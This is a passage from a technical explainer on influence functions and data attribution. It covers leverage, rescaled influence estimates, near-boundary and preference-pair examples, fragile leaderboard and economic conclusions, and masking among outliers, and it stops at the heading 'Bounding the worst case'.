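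The general rule is easiest to state for an example's effect on its own prediction. For a fixed error y − ŷ₋, the actual effect is proportional to h, but the first-order estimate is proportional to h(1 − h). The estimate grows with leverage up to h = 1/2 and then falls back toward zero. So outliers top the ranking when their leverage is moderate, or when it is high and the label is wrong enough to compensate. (A second outlier close to the first can also lower both scores, even when neither has extreme leverage alone.)

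### Carrying this over to neural networks

The influence formula for a neural network has the same form, with the gradient of the example's loss in place of both the residual and the inputs, and the inverse curvature matrix in place of (XᵀX)⁻¹.

In logistic regression, the simplest case, Koh and Liang show that a training example's score contains the factor 1 − q, where q is the probability the model gives to the example's label. The factor is 0.01 when q is 0.99 and 0.9 when q is 0.1, so the poorly fitted example counts 90 times as much, other things being equal. When they left this factor out, many training images that should have scored close to zero looked influential. Networks that choose among several labels, or among the words of a vocabulary, behave similarly, because the gradient at the output is the predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from that of the correct answer.

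The inverse curvature matrix then magnifies any part of the gradient that points in a direction where data are scarce. If the loss curves a hundred times less in one direction than in another, the matrix multiplies a gradient component in the flatter direction by a factor a hundred times larger. Koh and Liang describe the matrix as measuring the resistance of the other training points, and a change that affects only rare inputs meets resistance from few of them. Damping limits the multiplier in any direction to 1/λ.

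To see why the same outlier can turn up for unrelated queries, split the size of the score into three factors:

|I(z)| = √(∇fᵀH⁻¹∇f) × √(∇L(z)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z)) × |c|

The first factor depends only on the behavior being explained, the second only on the training example, and c on both. c is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients after H⁻¹ has stretched the space, so it lies between −1 and 1. Up to sign, the square of the second factor is the example's self-influence, which is its influence score on its own loss. In linear regression, this square equals n e²h, which again combines residual and leverage.

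Suppose a relevant training example has a second factor of 1 and a cosine of 0.2 with the query, while an unrelated outlier has a second factor of 50 and a cosine of only 0.01. Their scores are proportional to 0.2 and 0.5, so the outlier ranks higher. Cosines this small are common by chance in a high-dimensional space. For another query, the outlier's cosine might be −0.01, which would place it among the examples that most reduce the behavior.

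Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024), in *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers*, looked for this pattern in a classifier of dogs and fish. They listed the most influential training images for many test images and counted how often each training image appeared. The images that appeared often usually had high loss, and the most frequent were ambiguous pictures that a person would struggle to label. For influence functions with two training images per list, the lists for two random test images had an average overlap of 0.14, on a scale from 0 (no shared images) to 1 (identical lists).

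The overlap was lower, at 0.04, for datamodels, a method that observes the effect of leaving examples out by training many models on random subsets of the data. But the most frequent images under datamodels were also ambiguous, which suggests that such images do affect many predictions and that the gradient-based scores exaggerate how many. Nematov and colleagues warn against simply discarding ambiguous training images, since they may correctly explain similarly ambiguous test images.

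In language models, gradients can be large for reasons that have little to do with content. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) explains that *LESS*, a method for selecting fine-tuning data, compares gradients by cosine so that long answers don't dominate through the size of their gradients. Dai and colleagues also divided their scores by a measure of gradient size, to stop a few sentences from dominating the search for grammatical evidence.

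The direction of an example's gradient can also give it a high score. In the music generators that Han and colleagues studied, the examples that ranked high for every clip stood out by the direction of their gradients, not their size. Their c was consistently large, which can happen when the queries resemble each other. Dividing by gradient size would not remove these examples from the top.

### Rescaled influence functions

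In linear regression the shortfall is exactly 1 − h, so dividing each score by 1 − h corrects it. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) extends the correction to other models. It starts from the Newton step, which uses the same gradients as the influence formula but computes the curvature matrix from only the data left after removal. For squared error the Newton step is exact. For logistic regression, Daryl Pregibon noticed in 1981 that it was very accurate, and Koh and colleagues found that its error was very small in most of their group-removal tests, even where the influence estimate had a large error.

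The Newton step needs a new matrix inversion for every set of examples someone might remove, and the effects of single examples no longer add up to the effect of a group. Rubinstein and Hopkins avoid both problems by calculating the Newton step for each example removed alone and adding the results. For logistic regression this amounts to dividing each ordinary influence estimate by 1 − h, with

h = ŷ(1 − ŷ) xᵀH⁻¹x / n

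where ŷ is the predicted probability of one of the two classes. Unlike in linear regression, leverage now depends on the prediction as well as on the inputs. The factor ŷ(1 − ŷ) is 0.25 when the model is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99 percent sure, even if it is sure of the wrong answer. The correction therefore matters most for examples with unusual inputs on which the model is undecided. Because it treats each example as if it were removed alone, it can't account for near-duplicates that hide each other's effects.

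The tests used logistic regression on word counts or on features from fixed, pretrained networks. The five main tasks were telling natural from artificial sounds, cats from dogs, cars from trucks, dogs from fish, and spam from ordinary email. These tasks had 512 to 3,294 features and 1,600 to 9,600 training examples. For each task, Rubinstein and Hopkins removed 0.1 to 5 percent of the training data and refitted the model. The removed sets were random examples, clusters of similar examples, or examples with high influence scores. They then compared the actual changes in predictions, test loss and training loss with the estimates.

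The rescaled estimates were close to the actual changes in nearly every case, though less so for the sound recordings. Ordinary influence functions usually predicted changes that were too small. For cats and dogs, they also ranked the removed sets incorrectly, because the amount of underestimation depended on how each set was chosen. Influence scores often rank groups well despite getting the sizes wrong, partly because when every example has similar leverage, dividing by 1 − h multiplies all the scores by about the same number and keeps their order. Outliers have different leverage from the other examples, so dividing by 1 − h can change the order.

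In a separate test, Rubinstein and Hopkins took a random test image of a car or truck, gave it the wrong label, added it to the training data and refitted the model. They then estimated how much removing the image would change the model's prediction for that same image. The rescaled estimates again followed the actual changes much more closely than the ordinary ones, which were too small. The test favors the correction, since leverage enters most directly into an example's effect on its own prediction. It measured the accuracy of the estimated effect, not how many planted images a search through the whole training set would find. Rubinstein and Hopkins don't expect the method to be a secure general defense against deliberately corrupted data.

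The correction makes little difference when no single example contributes much to the curvature. This happens when a data set has far more examples than features, because the average leverage is then small. On film reviews with 512 features and up to 40,000 examples, the two estimates were similar with all the data, but the ordinary one got worse as Rubinstein and Hopkins used fewer reviews. It also happens under strong regularization, a heavy penalty on large parameters, because the penalty adds curvature that remains whichever examples are removed. For the dogs and fish, where features outnumbered images, ordinary influence functions became accurate only under strong regularization.

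*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025), a later paper by the same two researchers, calculates how the errors of the two methods grow in a simplified setting, logistic regression on inputs drawn from a bell curve. Suppose k random examples are removed from n, the model has d parameters, and both k and d are much smaller than √n. Up to logarithmic factors, the Newton step's error grows as kd/n². When d is much larger than k, the influence estimate's error grows as k^(1/2)d^(3/2)/n². This is larger by a factor of √(d/k), or about 10 for one example and 100 parameters. Both errors shrink quickly as n grows, so the difference matters mainly when the dataset is small relative to the model.

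These results don't carry over directly to fine-tuning a large language model on a few thousand examples, although it looks like such a case. Rubinstein and Hopkins kept the features fixed, whereas fine-tuning usually changes them. Their method also needs the inverse curvature matrix, which can only be approximated for a large network. Most such approximations include damping, which lowers the leverage as regularization does. Dividing by 1 − h corrects only the error from linear extrapolation, which Bae and colleagues found to be a minor part of the gap between scores and retraining in most networks. A rescaled score for a neural network could therefore still be far from the effect of removing the outlier and retraining.

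## Why do examples and conclusions near a boundary depend on so few points?

A training example near the model's decision boundary, where the model is close to undecided, influences the parameters more than an example the model already gets right with confidence. Separately, a conclusion about the model can be near a threshold. If the model refuses a prompt 51 percent of the time, a small change in the parameters can reverse the conclusion that "the model refuses this prompt," whichever training examples cause that change.

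### Three examples in a logistic regression

Logistic regression adds up an example's weighted inputs to get a number s, the log-odds, and converts it into a probability p = σ(s), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The boundary lies at s = 0, where p is 0.5. With a label y of 1 or 0, the example's loss has these derivatives:

gradient = (p − y) x

curvature = p(1 − p) x xᵀ

In logistic regression, as in linear regression, the gradient is the residual times the inputs. The curvature weight, p(1 − p), makes leverage depend on the prediction.

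Pregibon (1981), in *Logistic Regression Diagnostics*, warned that these fits are "extremely sensitive" to outlying responses and extreme inputs, and adapted the linear-regression diagnostics to find both. Rodríguez explains in *Regression Diagnostics for Binary Data* that the method estimates the effect of deleting a point with a single step of the fitting algorithm, which amounts to the same division by 1 − h that rescaled influence functions use. Here h equals p(1 − p)q, where q measures how unusual the inputs are.

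The table compares three examples with equally unusual inputs (q = 2). The last two columns share an arbitrary unit.

| Example | Size of residual | Curvature weight | Leverage | First-order influence | One-step deletion effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and correct (p = 0.99, y = 1) | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Undecided (p = 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Confidently mislabeled (p = 0.99, y = 0) | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 1.01 |

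The mislabeled example has the largest first-order influence, 99 times that of the correct one, but almost no leverage. The undecided example has about half the mislabeled one's influence and 25 times its leverage. Because of this leverage, the undecided example's influence score is only half its actual effect, and after correcting for leverage, the two examples have almost the same effect. The q of 2 used here is deliberately high. With the low leverage typical of a large data set, the mislabeled example would still have about twice the effect of the undecided one.

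Leverage is therefore a poor way to screen for bad labels. The SAS manual *The LOGISTIC Procedure* cautions that leverage can shrink greatly when the predicted probability p is below about 0.1 or above about 0.9, so a low value in that range doesn't show that the inputs are ordinary.

Confidently mislabeled examples have the largest residuals, but clean data contain few of them, so near-boundary examples often fill the top of a ranking. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.99 to the correct label on 990 examples and 0.5 on 10 more. Those 10 are 1 percent of the data, but they account for 34 percent of the total absolute residual and, if all the inputs are of similar size, about 20 percent of the curvature.

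### Support vectors and a small neural network

The support vector machine, a classifier closely related to logistic regression, has a loss of exactly zero for any example on the correct side of the boundary by more than a fixed margin. Such an example has no gradient, so deleting it and refitting gives the same boundary. The fit depends only on the remaining examples, called support vectors, which lie on the margin, inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary. In logistic regression, the residual of a correctly classified example shrinks by a factor of roughly e for each extra unit of log-odds but never reaches zero, so every example keeps a little influence.

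*Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* (Dawid, Huembeli and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar pattern in a neural network small enough to have its curvature matrix computed exactly. The network sorted simulated quantum states into two phases, one with particles spread evenly and one with particles on alternate sites. For a test state deep inside the even phase, the five most helpful training states were the even ones closest to the transition between phases, and the five most harmful were the alternating ones closest to it. For a test state deep in the alternating phase, the most helpful training states lay part of the way toward the transition, even though others resembled the test state more.

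Dawid and colleagues attribute this to the inverse curvature matrix, which raises the scores of unusual examples. States near the transition were both ambiguous and unrepresentative, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a large residual from that of unusual inputs. It does show that ambiguous examples can be the most influential for a clear-cut case.

### Preference pairs

Preference training has a boundary too, at the point where a model rates two answers equally. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which one a person or another model preferred. They then usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score r and sets

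probability that A beats B = σ(r_A − r_B)

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard reward model, a network that scores answers, as a maximum-likelihood fit of this formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the procedure logistic regression on reward differences. A pair's residual is σ(−gap), where the gap is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's.

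Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs. It replaces the gap with a margin:

m = β × [log(π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)) − log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))]

Here π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under a fixed reference model, usually a copy of the starting model, and β is a constant. The loss is −log σ(m), and the pair's gradient is weighted by σ(−m). This weight falls steadily as the margin grows, from 0.88 at a margin of −2 to 0.5 at zero, 0.12 at 2 and 0.01 at 4.6. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) derives this result and notes that every pair starts with a weight of exactly one half.

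The weight keeps rising past the boundary and is largest when the model prefers the wrong answer, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends training on pairs with small gaps because they give the largest gradients, but they do so only among pairs the model already ranks correctly. A pair with a flipped label, which the model confidently ranks in the opposite order to the label, gets nearly twice the weight of a tie.

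A pair's distance from this boundary reflects what the model has learned so far and may not match the difference in quality between the two answers. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) explains that at the first update every pair has a margin of zero, even if graders rated one answer far above the other. An easy pair may thus start with a weight of 0.5 and finish with 0.01. A gradient-based score computed only from the finished model would rate this pair as unimportant, although it may have influenced the model strongly early in training.

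A heavy weight also doesn't make a pair useful. For *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), researchers sampled 200 answers per prompt, scored them for reward, and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs from chosen parts of the reward distribution. Pairing an answer two standard deviations above the mean with one two below gave a length-corrected win rate of 48.18 percent, compared with 34.63 percent for pairing answers two and one standard deviations above the mean. One likely reason is that labels become noisy when answers are very similar, as *From Approximation to Emergence* warns. A near-boundary pair at the top of an influence ranking could therefore be an informative hard case or have a nearly random label, and someone has to read it to find out which.

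### Conclusions near a threshold

Now suppose the training examples are all ordinary but the question is close to a boundary. A prompt that a model refuses 51 percent of the time has refusal log-odds of ln(0.51/0.49), or 0.04. A prompt it refuses 99 percent of the time has log-odds of 4.6. Lowering both log-odds by 0.1 reduces the first refusal rate to 48.5 percent and the second to 98.9 percent. If an evaluator records whether the model refuses more often than not, only the first verdict changes.

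If each of the most influential training examples adds 0.01 to the log-odds, and their effects are additive, removing five of them reverses the first verdict. Reversing the second would take more than 460, even though the examples could have identical scores in both cases. A claim that "five examples decide whether the model refuses" may therefore reflect the choice of prompt more than the examples.

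### Finding the points a conclusion depends on

Economists face the same issue when a study concludes that a policy helped or had no significant effect. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021) ask how much a result could change if one dropped the small share of the data that affects it most. Testing every possible subset is infeasible because there are over a billion ways to drop 4 points from 400, and trying them all would take more than 33 years at one second per analysis.

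Their approximation, the Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation, uses influence scores instead:

1. Express the conclusion as a number f, and work out the change Δ that would reverse it. For the sign of an effect, Δ is the size of the effect.
2. Compute every data point's influence score on f from the original fit.
3. Sort the scores and add up the largest ones in the chosen direction until the predicted change exceeds Δ.
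4. Remove those points and refit.

If refitting the model without the selected points reverses the conclusion, then removing that many points is enough to reverse it, however crude the approximation used to select them. If the conclusion holds, removing a different set of the same size might still reverse it.

In a Mexican trial of microcredit (small loans to poor households), access to loans appeared to lower business profits by $4.55 per two weeks, with a standard error of $5.88, across about 16,500 households. Based on influence scores, removing a single household was predicted to raise the estimate by $4.95, enough to change its sign. The refitted estimate was +$0.40, almost exactly as predicted. Removing 15 households changed the estimate to a statistically significant gain of $7.03, with a standard error of $2.55.

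That estimate was not significant, but Broderick and colleagues found fragile results among significant ones too. In Oregon, a 2008 lottery gave low-income adults the chance to enroll in Medicaid, the public health insurance program. Survey answers from 23,741 people showed improvements on all seven health measures, most with p-values well below 0.01. Removing between 73 and 286 people, depending on the measure and the type of analysis, reversed the sign of the estimated effect. For the number of days on which poor health did not limit usual activities, removing 10 people made the improvement non-significant.

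Other conclusions held up much better. Progresa, a Mexican program of cash grants, raised consumption among the poor households that received the money. Reversing that result required dropping 345 observations in one of the two main survey periods and 697 in the other, or 3.6 and 6.6 percent. The program also appeared to raise consumption among their better-off neighbors, but dropping only 21 and 30 observations changed the sign of that result, and dropping three in either period made it statistically insignificant.

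### Signal, noise and outliers

One might blame the fragile results on outliers or on a badly chosen model. Broderick and colleagues argue that neither is necessary, and that the main cause is a weak signal compared with the noise. Let s be the root mean square of all n influence scores. Then the largest predicted change from dropping a share α of the data is s × T, where T depends on α and on the shape of the distribution of scores. The method predicts a reversal when

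Δ/s ≤ T

The left side is the signal-to-noise ratio. T can't exceed √(α(1 − α)), which is just under 0.1 when α is 1 percent. At that α, T is 0.0266 for normally distributed scores and only 0.0022 for draws from the Cauchy distribution, which has extremely heavy tails. So heavy tails make a conclusion harder to reverse by this method at a given noise level, but outliers can make it easier to reverse by raising s.

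More data don't solve the problem. The usual standard error, s/√n, shrinks as the sample grows, but s and T settle at constant values. With a million points and normally distributed scores, dropping the worst 1 percent could reverse the sign of an effect almost 27 standard errors from zero. In a large enough sample, dropping a small share can also always make a non-significant result significant. To rule out a wrong model as the cause, Broderick and colleagues simulated 5,000 points from exactly the linear relationship they then fitted. When the noise was high enough, dropping under 1 percent of the points was still predicted to change the sign of the slope.

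Fragility doesn't require outliers, though they clearly contribute in some cases. Removing the one Mexican household cut the standard error from 5.88 to 3.19, so it accounted for about 70 percent of the estimate's variance. The Progresa data are better evidence that trimming outliers is not enough, because the original researchers had already removed the non-poor households with the highest consumption. Broderick and colleagues also jointly analyzed seven microcredit trials using a model designed for heavy-tailed profits, but removing 74 observations, 0.21 percent of the data, still reversed the estimated average effect on positive profits.

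Skipping the refit would have been misleading for another parameter in that model, which measured how much the effect on positive profits varied between countries. The approximation predicted that removing 177 selected points would lower the estimate from −3.10 to −4.97, on a logarithmic scale. Refitting without those points raised it to −1.60 instead.

The method also works when a conclusion is a position in a ranking. In *Could Dropping a Few Cells Change the Takeaways from Differential Expression?*, Shiffman, Giordano and Broderick (2023) applied it to a comparison of gene activity in healthy and diseased cells. Dropping one of more than a thousand cells changed the conclusions about hundreds of genes and replaced two or more of the top ten groups of related genes.

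### Two votes on a leaderboard

Leaderboards for language models combine a threshold with the likelihood used for reward models. On Chatbot Arena, users send a prompt to two models and vote for the better answer. The site fits the Bradley–Terry model to these votes, which gives each language model a score. This is a logistic regression in which each vote's inputs are +1 for one model, −1 for the other and 0 for the rest.

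Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, used the approximation to find votes whose removal would change first place, then removed them and refitted the scores.

| Data | Judge | Votes or games removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Game results | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
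| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| ATP tennis | Match results | 6 of 278 | 2.16% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

On Chatbot Arena, two votes were enough to swap the top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4. In each vote, one of the two had lost to a much weaker model, Vicuna-13b or StripedHyena-Nous-7B. Those losses were very unlikely under the fitted scores, so the votes had large residuals, like the confidently mislabeled example in the logistic regression. When Huang and colleagues showed the answers to GPT-5.1, it favored the losing answer both times.

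Still, the two votes were no more responsible for the ranking than any other vote with the same two models and the same result. The Bradley–Terry model ignores the text of the prompts and answers, so all such votes have exactly the same score. The ranking was fragile because the gap between the leaders was small. Huang and colleagues tested this by deleting every contest involving the second-placed model, which widened the gap. It then took 38 votes to unseat the leader, and 63 after they deleted the second- to fifth-placed models. Lower down the list, one well-chosen vote was enough to change which models made the top 10.

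Removing votes at random had much less effect. Huang and colleagues dropped a random 1 percent of the votes 100 times for each data set. The top model in Chatbot Arena's human-judged ranking stayed the same in 77 of the trials, and the top model in every other ranking stayed the same in all 100. But a leader that changes in 23 of 100 random trials is close to tied. The site's alternative ranking accounts for near ties by letting models share a rank when their confidence intervals overlap. That ranking was harder to change, though removing 29 votes still changed which models ranked first.

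MT-bench was far more robust. Huang and colleagues suggest that its 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges explain this. Expert judges can't be the whole explanation, since the version judged by a language model also withstood the loss of more than 1 percent of its votes. MT-bench also compares only six models, and a wider gap between the top two, GPT-4 and Claude-v1, would also make the ranking harder to change.

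Failing to find a small decisive set of votes doesn't prove that a ranking is robust, because, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, their method can miss votes whose effects mask one another.

### From leaderboards to reward models

A reward model uses the same likelihood, so the weight on a single comparison depends on the score gap in the same way. The threshold argument also applies, because a small shift in the model's parameters can reverse the order of two answers with nearly equal scores.

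The leaderboard study did not test whether a handful of preference pairs can cause such a shift in practice, so this remains an inference. A leaderboard has one parameter per language model and a single best fit, so refitting it without some votes shows exactly what effect those votes had. A reward model is a large network that uses the same parameters for every prompt, so one pair can affect scores on unrelated prompts. Thousands of other pairs may also keep those parameters from changing much when a few pairs are removed, and retraining adds randomness. Researchers have begun to score preference pairs by their influence. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) describes doing this for a reward model trained on about 8,500 comparisons of summaries, few enough that retraining without the top-scored pairs is practical.

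It is also unclear how much a reversed comparison would matter. Comparisons are easiest to reverse when the two answers have almost the same reward, and reversing them does no harm if the answers are interchangeable. It is more serious when a reward model scores a refusal and a compliant answer almost equally, because a few preference pairs might then determine which of the two later training favors.

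## How can influential examples hide one another?

Deleting one example at a time can mislead when several examples pull the fit in the same direction. If only one is removed, the others keep the fit where it was, so each looks unimportant even if together they control the result. Statisticians call this masking. *An adaptive, automatic multiple-case deletion technique for detecting influence in regression* (Roberts, Zheng and Martin) describes a masked observation as one whose influence shows only after one or more others are deleted. A related error is swamping, in which ordinary points look influential because unusual ones have distorted the model.

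### A second copy of the outlier

The earlier example had six points, five on the line y = x and an outlier at (10, 0). Adding a second copy of the outlier lowers the least-squares slope from −0.148 to −0.25.

| Point | Residual | Leverage | Cook's distance | Change in slope when removed alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −2.14 | 0.343 | 0.51 | −0.163 |
| (2, 2) | −0.89 | 0.255 | 0.05 | −0.045 |
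| (3, 3) | 0.36 | 0.193 | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| (4, 4) | 1.61 | 0.155 | 0.08 | 0.024 |
| (5, 5) | 2.86 | 0.143 | 0.22 | 0 |
| (10, 0), each copy | −0.89 | 0.455 | 0.17 | 0.102 |

Removing one copy of the outlier changes the slope by 0.102. Removing both changes it by 1.25, 12.2 times as much, and restores the slope of 1. Removing (1, 1), which is not an outlier, changes the slope by 0.163, so ranking points by the size of their single-deletion effects puts it above either outlier. The two outliers mask each other and swamp (1, 1).

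The other diagnostics also fail to flag the outlier once it is duplicated. Its Cook's distance was 10.2 with one copy in the data, by far the highest, but with two copies each has only 0.17, less than (1, 1) and (5, 5). Each copy's leverage is 0.455, down from 0.836 for the single copy and below Welsch and Kuh's warning level of twice the average (here 0.571). Each copy's studentized residual is −0.64, which is unremarkable.

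Looking at the sign of the effect helps a little. Removing (1, 1) lowers the slope, so someone searching only for points whose removal raises it would still list the two outliers first. But the outliers' individual effects add up to a predicted change of 0.205, which would leave the slope slightly negative, so that person would wrongly conclude that removing both could not reverse the trend.

### Libya and Jamaica

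Welsch and Kuh found masking in real data in 1977, in a regression of 50 countries' savings rates on age structure, income and income growth. Libya stood out as an extreme point, so they removed it and ran the diagnostics again. Jamaica, which had not stood out before, now had high leverage and changed the coefficients more than any other country. Both countries had unusual values for income growth.

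There had been a clue in the first fit. The correlation between two points' residuals depends only on the hat matrix, and its square is

h₁₂² / ((1 − h₁)(1 − h₂))

where h₁ and h₂ are the two leverages and h₁₂ is the off-diagonal entry for the pair, often called the cross-leverage. Cross-leverage measures how far one point's prediction moves when the other's label changes. For Libya and Jamaica the squared correlation was 0.173, the highest of any pair. For the two copies of (10, 0) it is 0.70.

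Welsch and Kuh suggested removing the worst point, recomputing everything and repeating, but they cautioned that this "does not fully cope" with groups of points. They returned to the stepwise procedure in their 1980 book with David Belsley, *Regression Diagnostics*.

The duplicated outlier shows why that caution was justified. If we repeatedly delete the point with the largest Cook's distance, we remove (1, 1), then (2, 2), then (3, 3). The fitted slope is then −0.79, further from the true slope than at the start, and both outliers remain.

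Atkinson (2009), in *Regression Diagnostics and the Forward Search 1*, gives a similar case with 21 observations, 17 along a line and four in a cluster well off it. The cluster pulls the fitted line toward itself, and a plot of the deletion residuals shows nothing odd. Atkinson's remedy is to judge each point against a part of the data known to be clean, which a robust fit can supply. According to Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, his 1986 paper on masking used a robust fit to pick out suspect points and then single-point measures to confirm them.

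In 1995 A. J. Lawrance distinguished the joint influence of two points, which is the effect of deleting both, from the conditional influence of one, which is the effect of deleting it after the other has been deleted. For the duplicated outlier, either copy alone has an influence of only 0.102 on the slope, but the conditional influence is 1.148 and the joint influence is 1.25. Lawrance, and Chatterjee and Hadi in an earlier book, found that the degree of masking depends on the two points' residuals, leverages and cross-leverage.

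### Amplification

For identical copies, the size of the error has a simple formula. Suppose the data contain c copies of an example, each with leverage h. Together they act like one point with leverage ch, so their shared residual e is only 1 − ch times the error the model would make on them if it had seen none of them. Repeating the earlier argument for a single point, the changes in the coefficients are

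removing one copy: −(XᵀX)⁻¹x e / (1 − h)

removing all c copies: −c(XᵀX)⁻¹x e / (1 − ch)

Dividing the second by the first shows that removing all c copies has c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the effect of removing one, as Hu and colleagues prove. With c = 2 and h = 0.455, the ratio is the 12.2 found above. It always exceeds c and grows without limit as ch approaches 1. With a third copy of the outlier, removing one would move the slope by 0.038 and removing all three would move it by 1.29, about 34 times as much.

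Hu and colleagues call this amplification, because the group's effect exceeds the sum of its members' effects. A slightly better approximation may not be enough to capture it. The factor 1/(1 − ch) is the sum of the series 1 + ch + (ch)² + …, and the ordinary influence function keeps only the 1. For the two outliers, that gives an estimated joint effect of 0.112. Second-order group influence also keeps the next term, which raises the estimate to 0.213, about a sixth of the true 1.25. When ch is near 1, the series converges slowly, so many of its terms matter.

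### Cancellation

Interactions can also make a group's effect smaller than that of one of its members. In the earlier example with a single outlier at (10, 0), moving (4, 4) up to (4, 5) makes the slope −0.151. Removing the outlier then raises the slope by 1.251, and removing (4, 5) raises it by 0.009, the second-largest increase from any single removal. But removing both raises it by 1.151, less than removing the outlier alone.

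This happens because removing the outlier reverses the effect of (4, 5) on the slope. With the outlier present, (4, 5) lies above the fitted line and slightly to the left of the average input, so it tilts the line downward. Without the outlier, the average input falls from 4.17 to 3. The point is now to the right of the average and tilts the line upward, so removing it lowers the slope.

The best pair to remove is the outlier and (5, 5). Removing both raises the slope by 1.451. You would not find this pair by ranking points by their single effects, because removing (5, 5) alone lowers the slope by 0.049.

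Hu and colleagues prove that choosing a group by its members' single effects can fail in both ways, even when those effects are exact. Their proofs use linear regression in which every label lies exactly on a plane except those of two points (or two sets of identical copies). The behavior function is the prediction at a test point between the two. If the two points have any cross-leverage, some choice of label errors makes the method pick the wrong pair. The method is safe when all cross-leverages are zero. The proofs show that failure is possible for a test point chosen to make the algebra tractable, but not how often it happens in real data.

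### Remove, rescore, repeat

The obvious repair is to update the ranking after each removal. Kuschnig, Zens and Crespo Cuaresma (2021), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, turned the old stepwise idea into an algorithm for finding influential sets:

1. Fit the model and compute each example's effect on the quantity of interest.
2. Remove the example with the largest effect in the chosen direction.
3. Refit, recompute all the effects and repeat until the conclusion changes or the set reaches a size limit.

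It matters that the algorithm searches for changes in a fixed direction. When it searches for a higher slope in the seven-point example, it first removes one copy of the outlier. This raises the other copy's effect from 0.102 to 1.148, so the algorithm removes that copy next. In the cancellation example, it removes the outlier and then correctly removes (5, 5).

Kuschnig and colleagues showed the advantage of an adaptive algorithm over a fixed ranking on 50 simulated points, where three extreme points masked a second influential group. Both methods removed the three extreme points first. The adaptive algorithm then started removing the second group, but the fixed ranking next removed ordinary points in the opposite corner of the plot and did not reach the second group until the 36th removal.

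They also reanalyzed the seven microcredit trials that Broderick and colleagues had studied, counting how many households one must drop to reverse the estimated effect on profits and make the reversed effect significant at the 1 percent level. For Ethiopia, summing the original scores gave 117 of 3,113 households, while the adaptive algorithm gave only 13. The other differences were smaller, with the count falling from 74 to 54 in the Philippines and from 35 to 33 in Morocco. The two methods gave almost the same number for changing the sign without requiring significance.

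Kuschnig and colleagues also tried an intermediate method, which keeps the original ranking but refits the model to measure the removals' actual effect. For these trials, its results were close to those of the adaptive algorithm. So the figure of 117 seems to have been too high mainly because it was based on adding up the effects of removing each point alone, and one refit at each candidate size would have corrected most of the error.

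Hu and colleagues tested adaptive removal on three tasks: predicting the strength of concrete with linear regression, classifying simulated waveforms with logistic regression, and classifying handwritten digits with a small neural network. For every group size, the adaptive method found groups with a larger average effect than the one-pass ranking did, and its groups had the larger effect on more of the individual test examples.

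Adaptive removal takes far more computation when the model is slow to refit. For a regression with 75,000 data points and 50 inputs, Huang and colleagues needed 0.05 seconds to add up exact single effects and 76 seconds for adaptive removal. A neural network must be retrained after each removal, and Hu and colleagues averaged over five runs to reduce the noise from random seeds. With five runs per removal, choosing 100 examples one by one would take 500 training runs. Even for their small network, they used approximations to reduce the computation.

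Adaptive removal can still fail because it never puts an example back. Suppose one cluster has the largest joint effect, but the examples in another have larger individual effects. The algorithm starts by removing examples from the second cluster, and if it may remove only as many examples as one cluster contains, it can no longer remove the whole first cluster. Hu and colleagues' guarantee covers only pairs of points with cancellation, and only if the single most influential point belongs to the best pair.

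### How often do single scores miss a decisive set?

Most people running such a check want to know whether any small set would overturn their conclusion, more than they want to find the best set. Huang and colleagues therefore count a method as failing only if dropping at most 1 percent of the data can change the sign of a regression coefficient and the method doesn't detect this. In the stricter version of the test, they drop the points the method selects and refit the regression, so a method fails only if it selected the wrong points.

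Adding up single effects failed even this version on four data sets with groups of outliers:

| Data | Points that decide the sign | Slope with them | Slope without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, two groups with the same downward trend | 10 of 1,010 | 0.52 | −0.99 |
| Simulated, inputs nearly constant in the main group | 10 of 1,010 | 7.40 | −1.04 |
| Activity of two genes in mouse brain cells | 172 of 65,539 | 0.536 | −0.003 |
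| House price against swimming pool area | 3 of 340 | 207.78 | −6.66 |

Using influence scores or exact deletions for the single effects made no difference. In both simulations, the methods chose some of the ten outliers and some ordinary points. On the gene data, the slope stayed positive even though the methods could drop up to 656 cells, almost four times as many as necessary. Adaptive removal found a decisive set every time.

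Huang and colleagues also prove how bad the error can get. As two outliers with the same input and nearly the same label move further from the other data, the sum of their exact single effects tends to zero, but their joint effect generally does not.

These examples show what can happen in plausible data, but they aren't a random sample of analyses. Huang and colleagues looked for failures, and also report real data sets on which every method succeeded. They had thinned the housing data so that three houses made up about 1 percent of it. The decisive points also had extreme leverage and were easy to see on a scatter plot. That is reassuring for a regression with one input, but a model with a billion parameters has no equivalent plot.

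### Bounding the worst case

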